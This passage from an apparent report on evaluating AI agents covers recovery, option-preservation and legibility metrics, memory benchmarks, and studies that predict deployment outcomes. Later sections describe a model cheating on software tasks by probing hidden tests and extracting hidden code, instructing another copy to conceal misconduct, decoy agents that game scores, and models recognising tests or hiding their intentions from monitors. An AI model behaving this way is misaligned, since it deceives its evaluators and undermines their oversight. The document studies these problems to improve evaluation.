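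Measures with the same name can give different results. Baker and colleagues used five metrics in DARPA's lifelong-learning programme and grouped them by the capability each was meant to assess. One team compared two ways of learning to classify household objects.

| Metric | What it compares | Value for no difference | Factorised model | Meta-learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Later and first performance on a task | 0 | −0.44 | −20.81 |
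| Forward transfer | Performance on a new task before and after learning another | 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Backward transfer | Performance on an old task before and after learning a new one | 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Relative performance | The system and a single-task expert | 1 | 1.94 | 2.38 |
| Sample efficiency | How quickly the system and the expert learn | 1 | 1.61 | 3.40 |

Baker and colleagues group the last two metrics under scalability, and the meta-learned model does better on both. They also group forward and backward transfer under one heading, but only backward transfer changed much. It fell along with performance maintenance, which they put under a different heading, although they acknowledge that those two overlap. Two models are too few for a meaningful correlation, and the performance maintenance score of −20.81 has a standard deviation of 15.22.

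Forward and backward transfer may disagree because at least one of the metrics is noisy or poorly designed. Or "transfer" may cover two abilities, since helping with a task the system has not yet learned is different from improving one it already knows. The programme's calculations could also make the results differ, because forward transfer uses only the first occurrence of each pair of tasks, while backward transfer can use every later block of learning.

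Repeated runs help a tester choose between these interpretations, because noise weakens correlations in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure).

Reliability is the share of a score's variation that reflects stable differences between systems. If two measures each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.4. If each has a reliability of 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.4 implies a true correlation of about 0.44, and the tester should probably stop treating the two as measures of the same property.

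### Damaging one property on purpose

To find out what makes a score change, a tester can damage one property and check which scores fall. This is more direct than looking at a correlation, which doesn't show the cause. Emmons and colleagues tested their grader this way by scrambling good chains of thought. The table shows invented results for a similar test of the marquee agent.

| Deliberate damage | Shifts recovered from | Options kept | Reader predictions correct |
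|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| Freeze the agent's notes before the shift | 35% | 84% | 73% |
| Remove the firm's backups | 79% | 60% | 75% |
| Strip the reasons from its records | 78% | 85% | 50% |

Each kind of damage lowers the score it targets much more than the other two scores, which is good evidence that the scores measure different things. If the first score had stayed near 80 per cent when the notes were frozen, it would be measuring whether the jobs succeeded, perhaps because of rush fees, rather than whether the agent had corrected what it knew.

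The tester also needs a harmless change for comparison. Stripping out the reasons makes the records shorter and may break up the text, and either effect could confuse a reader. Another group should therefore read records that keep all the reasons but have the same number of words cut elsewhere. If both groups do equally badly, the missing reasons are not the cause.

Damage to one property sometimes harms another. An agent that loses the reason for a booking rule may take longer to notice when the rule is out of date, so its recovery score would correctly fall. To test legibility alone, the tester can remove the reasons only from the copy that readers see. Removing backups will lower the option-preservation score only if some later requests require restoring something.

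A score that responds to severe damage may still miss ordinary damage. Removing 10%, 25%, 50% and then all of an agent's reasons would show how small a loss the score can detect. A legibility score that changes only when every reason is gone would be of little use to a firm whose agent omits one reason in ten.

### Whether persistence caused the gain

PAST-Bench has 26 families of tasks, and the agent starts a new session for each task in a family. In one family, a note corrects the date of a software release freeze from 14 June to 16 June, and a later task asks for the date without repeating it. Xue and colleagues ran each later task once with access to everything the agent had saved and once without, using the same model, prompt, tools and grader. Control tasks remove the earlier information, add distractions, leave outdated information in place or offer the wrong procedure.

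All seven models run in the agent Hermes scored 0.13 to 0.24 higher with access to saved state. Access probably caused the gain, but the comparison doesn't show which saved item helped or how. Xue and colleagues therefore checked whether each agent had saved, retrieved and updated the information the task required. With the same model, Hermes and another agent, nanobot, both gained 0.13 with access, but Hermes scored 0.64 on this check and nanobot scored 0.57.

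The gain is the agent's score with saved state minus its score without it, so it can grow because the agent gets worse without saved state. Adding a rule that forced Hermes to search its records before certain actions raised its gain from 0.13 to 0.17. But its score with saved state fell from 0.66 to 0.55, which means its score without saved state fell further, from 0.53 to 0.38. A firm choosing by the gain would pick the version that did worse in both conditions. Reports should therefore give both scores as well as the difference.

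Xue and colleagues suggest that future tests delete, replace or corrupt particular saved items. In the release example, a tester could change the saved date to 18 June. An agent that then answered "18 June" would almost certainly be relying on that note, while one that still answered "16 June" must have found the date elsewhere.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on machine-learning research. Five agents worked through series of related problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its session and files from problem to problem, and the other started afresh every time. The researchers gave scores out of 100 for the quality of the final solution and for "time-convergence", which is the quality of the best solution so far, averaged over the time limit.

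| Agent | Gain in time-convergence | Same gain, counted from the first valid solution | Gain in final quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.9 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.5 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

For most agents with saved state, the gain in "time-convergence" came from producing a first solution sooner, although the name suggests faster improvement. Kimi K3 took 9.5 minutes on average with its saved state and 18.7 minutes without it. When Qin and colleagues started the clock at the first valid solution, nearly all of Kimi's advantage disappeared. Starting sooner helps under a tight deadline, but it isn't evidence that an agent has become better at research.

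Qin and colleagues ran the whole comparison three times only for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its gain in time-convergence varied by up to 7.14 points, which they describe as small relative to the aggregate effects. That description is reasonable for Kimi and Sonnet, but the variation is larger than GPT-5.6 Sol's own average gain and more than twice GPT-5.4's.

Keeping a session also preserves code, files and familiarity with the tools, any of which could speed up the next problem. To isolate the effect of recorded lessons, Qin and colleagues started a new session for every problem in one series on forecasting energy data. The agents received summaries of their earlier experiments in that series, summaries from an unrelated series, or no summaries. Of the four agents with reported results, three produced first solutions that scored 2.6 to 5.9 points higher with the relevant summaries than with the unrelated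 ones, but had lower time-convergence. The fourth, Sonnet, had worse first solutions and higher time-convergence with the relevant summaries.

For Sonnet and GPT-5.4, relevant and unrelated summaries improved the final solution by similar amounts compared with no summary. If the test had compared only relevant summaries with none, the gain would have seemed to come from the agents' knowledge of energy forecasting. The unrelated summaries may have contained advice that helps with any problem, such as submitting a simple solution early. One series of five problems is weak evidence about memory in general, but the control is useful and easy to run. The marquee firm's tester could give the agent another firm's notes of the same length. If the agent recovered from the 72-hour rule just as quickly with those notes, the content of its own notes would not explain how quickly it recovered.

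### Composite scores

Some testers combine many measures into one number. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index for groups of agents that work together:

index = 0.30 × consistency + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination + 0.20 × boundaries.

Each group is the average of three measures, scaled so that 1 means perfect stability. The consistency group includes the similarity of answers to equivalent questions, and the boundaries group includes how often a person has to intervene. The first 20 interactions set the baseline. The index signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

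This threshold can hide severe problems. If the tool-use group fell to zero while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which isn't low enough to signal drift. If only the measure of human intervention fell to zero, the index would still be about 0.93.

Stability can also conflict with recovery. When the contractor moves to 72 hours' notice, a good agent changes the order in which it checks stock, books vans and confirms dates, so its tool-use score falls. An agent that keeps the old order looks stable even though its requests keep failing. An agent that performed badly in its first 20 interactions can get a high score by continuing to perform badly.

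Rath tested the index on 847 simulated workflows. Systems with a low index had a task success rate of 50.6 per cent, compared with 87.3 per cent for stable systems, and had 0.98 human interventions per task instead of 0.31. The difference in interventions follows partly from the index's definition, because human intervention is one of its 12 measures. The simulation also depends on assumptions about how agents change. Its results illustrate the values the index would take if those assumptions were right, but they are not evidence that agents in actual use drift at these rates.

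PAST-Bench's measure of whether an agent used its memory as intended has a similar weakness. It is the average of five equally weighted parts. One part rewards agents for not saving irrelevant entries, and another rewards them for doing as well on distant tasks as on nearby ones. If an empty memory counts as having no irrelevant entries, an agent that saved nothing could get full marks on both parts and score at least 0.4 overall.

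Combining measures makes sense when they are separate, noisy estimates of one property. For example, averaging readers' scores on several similar logs gives a steadier estimate of legibility. Combining measures of recovery, option preservation and legibility is much harder to justify, because a gain in one can cancel out a loss in another. In the invented example below, one agent signs an exclusive contract with a rival carrier, while the other corrects its note.

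| Agent | Recovery | Options | Legibility | Total, equal weights | Total, half on recovery | Total, half on options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the contract | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Corrects its note | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With equal weights, the agents tie. The contract scores higher if recovery gets half the weight, and the corrected note scores higher if options get half. No experiment can find the right weights, because they depend on how much the owner values being able to change carriers. Baker and colleagues concluded early in the DARPA programme that a single metric could not cover everything they wanted to assess, and they reported their five metrics separately.

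The owner could set a minimum for each property instead. With a minimum of 0.65, she would reject the agent that signs the contract, whatever its total.

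## Testing whether scores predict deployment and resist gaming

A minimum score of 0.65 protects the marquee firm's owner only if agents that reach it cause less trouble at work than agents that don't. Even a measure with good construct validity could fail to predict this, for example if the shifts in the test rarely happen in her trade.

### Comparing scores with later outcomes

A researcher could test whether scores predict how agents perform in deployment by scoring agents beforehand and then tracking their performance in use. Suppose 120 hire firms take part for six months, and a lottery assigns each firm one of 30 agents. Before any firm starts, the researcher publishes the analysis plan and a sealed copy of the scores. The firms then record four outcomes.

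| Outcome | What the firm records | Score that should predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair hours | Staff time spent correcting the agent's work, per 100 bookings | Recovery |
| Time to restore service | Hours from a failure until bookings run normally again | Recovery |
| Requests that became impossible | Later requests that nobody could meet because of something the agent did | Option preservation |
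| Takeover time | Minutes until a colleague's first correct contribution after a handoff | Legibility |

The test is whether the new scores improve on predictions from mean task success alone:

gain = 1 − (error using all the scores) / (error using task success alone).

If task success predicts repair hours with an average error of 8 hours, and adding the other scores cuts the error to 6, the gain is 2/8, or 0.25. The researcher has to calculate the gain on agents left out of the fitting, because extra predictors usually fit the original data better even when they have no predictive value. Publishing the plan in advance prevents the researcher from picking out chance successes afterwards. Three scores and four outcomes make 12 pairs, and if the scores had no predictive value, 12 independent tests at the 5 per cent level would still have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one apparent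 success.

The number of agents matters more than the number of firms, because firms with the same agent share the same scores. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports a small analysis of this kind within a benchmark, leaving out one of six models at a time. Adding results from separate probe tests raised the share of variation explained from 0.152 to 0.154, while adding measures taken from the agents' runs lowered it to 0.083. With only six models, either change is weak evidence of whether such measures would help in a larger study.

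No known study has tested whether scores for recovery, option preservation and legibility predict performance in deployment and resist gaming. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argue for ranking agents by how well their rankings carry over to new conditions. They cite a competition in which the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 for 20 planning entries and −0.13 for 13 execution entries, though the second figure could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45. They have designed a pilot study but not run it, and they have no data linking rankings to outcomes in deployment, such as how often operators override an agent. Many firms have deployment data but no benchmark scores to compare with it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that teams in 75 per cent of its case studies used no benchmark set and relied on user feedback,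 monitoring and comparisons between live versions.

The closest completed work, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecasts how often a chatbot will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They graded the replies, and their forecast for each kind of misbehaviour was the share of replies that showed it. After the new model's release, they graded real conversations with it in the same way.

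For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecasts narrowly beat estimates based on deliberately difficult prompts, but did not beat the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) emphasises the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation did much better. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, so a developer can't limit the forecasts to those categories. The researchers also updated their method after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the outcomes.

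A study of marquee agents should include the same simple baseline. If the firm is replacing its agent, the researcher could predict that next quarter's repair hours will equal last quarter's. A recovery score that predicts repair hours no better than this baseline would be of little use to the owner.

### Rare failures, updates and interventions

The worst failures may be too rare to appear in the study. If agents destroy irreplaceable records once in every 4,000 firm-weeks, a study of 120 firms over 26 weeks (3,120 firm-weeks) has a 46 per cent chance of recording no such loss. OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about one case in 200,000 messages. The main analysis should therefore use a common outcome, such as repair hours, and the researcher can describe rare losses individually.

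The test also has to account for how much work each agent did. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that calculating an incident rate requires a record of exposure, such as hours of work or number of tool calls, as well as a count of incidents. An agent with six failures in 3,000 bookings has a lower failure rate than one with four in 500.

Agents will also change during the six months. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence about a system expires when its model, data or tools change, so if a provider replaces the model in March, January's score describes an agent that no longer exists. Firms could agree to freeze their agents, but they would then miss security fixes. Otherwise the researcher has to score every version and decide which one caused each outcome, which may not be the one running at the time. For example, a storage contract that one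 version signed in February could still be costing the owner money in May, after two updates.

Human intervention is harder to account for, because it can make a more dangerous agent look safer. Suppose agent P attempts ten harmful actions a month and a wary supervisor stops eight, while agent Q attempts four and a trusting supervisor stops one. P causes two harms and Q causes three, so P looks safer even though it attempts more. If supervisors watch low-scoring agents more closely, an accurate score could appear not to predict harm.

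Withholding the scores from the firms would reduce this effect, and counting interventions alongside harms would show that P attempted more than twice as many harmful actions. But a researcher who discovers before the study that an agent deletes backups should warn the firm, even if doing so spoils the comparison. *READY or Not* (2026) instead examines which oversight policy reaches a set reliability target at the lowest cost. That helps a firm decide how much checking to pay for, but the result describes the agent and its supervisor together.

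### Replaying weeks of real events

Replaying past events is a step between a simulation and a live study, and it costs less than a live study. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replays real news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts on a simulated clock. The agent can see only what was public at the simulated time, and the clock advances only when the agent waits. All the events happened after 1 March 2026, which is later than the known training cutoffs of the models tested, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them.

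The eight tasks last between two weeks and two months. In one, the agent looks after an investment account for 14 days. It must place a protective order within two hours of each of 29 trades and answer two demands for funds within four hours. The broker raises its funding requirement twice during the run, so the task includes an announced rule change.

Jin and colleagues tested eight models with three ways of deciding when the agent acts. The agent can choose how long to sleep, write a program that wakes it when certain events happen, or follow a schedule that it can add to. They ran each combination of model and method three to six times. The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's average scores, with standard deviations between runs in brackets. Most scores are percentages of work done correctly and on time. For forecasting, 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the overall frequency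 of "yes".

| Task | Sleeps | Writes a watching program | Follows a schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a daily digest of popular posts | 98.9 (2.0) | 98.9 (2.0) | 100.0 (0.0) |
| Record company filings | 10.0 (10.3) | 76.2 (13.7) | 61.4 (23.1) |
| Look after the investment account | 76.2 (12.0) | 49.4 (40.5) | 68.3 (6.9) |
| Forecast world events | 15.0 (8.2) | 31.7 (12.2) | 7.0 (24.1) |

The same model did very well or very badly at recording filings depending on how it woke up, and no wake-up method was best for every task. Among the five strongest models on each task, the largest source of variation was always the difference between repeated runs of the same model and wake-up method. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the daily digest for a week, slept for three weeks, and then tried to send the missing digests on the last day. The marquee firm would get only one run of its agent, so both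 the average and the spread between runs matter to the owner.

Agents also tended to keep bad habits. On a task of predicting popular Reddit posts, a Qwen3.7-Plus run that checked every 12 hours scored 5.5, while runs that checked every six hours scored 38. Running three copies and following whichever had done best so far raised the average score in all six combinations tested on this task, at about 1.6 times the cost, but didn't consistently help with predicting market movements. A written memory of past results helped less reliably, which suggests that an agent can keep a poor strategy even when its notes contain evidence against it.

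ReLiveGym doesn't measure recovery, option preservation or legibility, but a tester could add those measures to a replay. For example, the marquee firm's agent could work through last year's enquiries, including the contractor's change of notice period, and the tester could grade its notes after each replayed week.

However, the replayed events would stay the same whatever the agent did. If it quoted a customer twice the usual price, last year's record would still show her paying the deposit. Replay can test how an agent responds to outside events, but not how customers and contractors respond to the agent. ReLiveGym's web forms keep what the agent enters, so a tester can still examine mistakes in the firm's own records.

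A language model could supply the missing reactions. Williams and colleagues used one to imitate the tools in real coding sessions. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a second model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, up from 11.6 per cent without these aids. This is good evidence that the simulation looks realistic, but weaker evidence that it responds correctly to new actions, because a simulated contractor could write convincing emails and still accept bookings that the real one would refuse.

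### Agents built to cheat the scores

*What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a blog post by shash42, argues that a benchmark measures the simplest way to raise its score. In one benchmark of questions about images, models could answer at least half correctly without seeing the images. The post advises developers to look for such shortcuts before release by trying to raise the score themselves. To test measures of recovery, option preservation and legibility, a tester could build decoy agents that exploit each measure and check that they rank below an honest agent.

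A decoy can get a good recovery score by performing badly before the shift. If its performance then stays flat, like agent A's, it shows no loss against its own earlier level. Measuring all agents against the same fixed reference level removes this advantage. Suppose an honest agent scores 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 after the contractor's rule change, while the decoy scores 0.6 throughout. With a reference of 0.9, the honest agent's shortfalls add up to an area of 0.6, and the decoy's add up to 1.5.

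A fixed reference would not reveal that an agent had memorised the shifts in the test. To check for this, the tester should keep some shifts secret and compare the agent's results on those with its results on the rest. In the planning competition that Patel and colleagues describe, average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks than on the public ones.

Option scores reward an agent that does nothing. Requiring agents to finish 80 of 100 tasks would exclude it. But if 20 of those tasks involve a commitment, such as reserving a marquee, a decoy agent could skip all 20, finish the rest and keep every option. Requiring agents to finish 80% of each kind of task would force the decoy to complete at least 16 of the 20, though it could still skip the four that close the most options. To remove that advantage, the tester can compare two agents only on tasks that both completed, and report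 how many each one skipped.

A legibility decoy writes tidy reports that leave out refunds, complaints and mistakes. Questions based on those reports would never reveal the omissions, so the tester has to take the questions from the full log. A random sample of log entries could easily miss the omitted ones if they are rare. If half the questions are about omitted entries, readers of the decoy's report can answer only the other half.

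This works only if the agent can't also edit the log. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, describes incidents OpenAI reported with its model GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct. For an agent with that tendency, the log needs to come from systems outside its control, such as the bank's record of refunds.

Automatic detectors can help find cheating, but they make mistakes. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) checked a detector against hand-labelled runs from a science benchmark. The detector caught 29 of the 38 cases in which the agent had copied the answer from a source, and wrongly flagged two of the 12 genuine solutions. Because most of these runs involved copying, 94 per cent of the flags were correct. That share would be much lower if cheating were rare, so a person would have to review the flags.

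### Three scores from the same runs

Testers who find cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR faced this choice in June 2026 when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon for software tasks at 50 per cent success. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In some tasks it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

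| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to solve tasks it might have solved honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which explains much of the uncertainty in the middle estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of the model's abilities. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

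Recovery tests will also need a rule for scoring cases in which the agent cheats. Suppose an agent faces 20 shifts, recovers honestly from nine, fails to recover from five, and passes the other six by reading a file in which the tester listed the changes. Its recovery rate is 45 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 64 per cent if the tester leaves those cases out, and 75 per cent if cheating counts as success. The first figure seems the safest for an owner deciding whether to hire the agent, because her contractor won't give the agent a list of his new rules. The tester should choose the main figure in advance and report the other two with it.

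### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. An agent with this ability might keep careful records only while it is being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. Its main score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The paper also cites Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Such rates are only a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because it can do so without writing that down.

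Ordinary tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts in each of six groups of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. Its written reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Basing a test on real work therefore removes many of the clues. ReLiveGym uses real events, but its instructions state the scoring metric and the end date, so an agent has good reason to think it is being tested.

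It is less clear how often recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

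Recovery scores are probably the hardest of the three for a test-aware agent to inflate, because an agent that knows it is being tested still doesn't know the contractor's new notice period. But it might expect a hidden change and check its notes more often. Option preservation and legibility depend more on how much care the agent chooses to take. A tester could run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. If the agent kept 90 per cent of options with the signs and 75 per cent without them, 75 per cent would be the better guide to its behaviour in deployment. Equal scores would be less informative, since the agent might have recognised both versions as tests.

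### Training on the scores

Developers could use these measures to train agents as well as test them, since an agent that practises on thousands of changing rules may well become better at correcting its notes. Keeping a measure out of formal training would not fully protect it from gaming, because developers and users will also try to raise any score that customers care about.

Training can teach an agent to satisfy a measure without improving the property it is meant to track. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly overt and that OpenAI had refrained from training against the model's chain of thought, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR adds that it could become more worried if later models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to evade detection. By the same reasoning, a legibility score that rises after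 training could mean that the agent has learned to hide its misconduct.

Recovery seems the most suitable of the three measures for training, because a program can generate new shifts and check the agent's notes against known facts. Training on option preservation is reasonable in a simulator if the later requests used for testing stay secret. For legibility, developers could reward reports that help readers answer questions correctly, but rewarding high clarity ratings would favour the tidy decoy. Penalising an agent when readers find planted errors in its work is especially risky, because the agent could avoid the penalty by making errors harder to find. Developers should therefore use planted errors and chain-of-thought monitoring only for testing.

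Testing an agent on kinds of shift that were not in its training can show how much of an improvement is real. If training raises the agent's score by 20 points on the shifts it practised and 18 points on new kinds, most of the gain carries over. If the score on new kinds rises by only 3 points, the agent has mostly learned the training set.

Developers can make the separate test less reliable by using it to choose between versions, even if they never train on it. If 50 equally good versions take a test with a random error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 11 points too high on average. The developer should retest the chosen version on fresh shifts and with new readers, preferably ones that an outside evaluator has kept private.

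Training agents on the scores could also break any link the six-month study found between scores and outcomes. Even if agents with high legibility scores had short takeover times before anyone trained on legibility, an agent trained on it might reach the same score by writing for the test's readers, and the office manager could still need an hour to take over its bookings. The researcher would have to repeat the study with trained agents.
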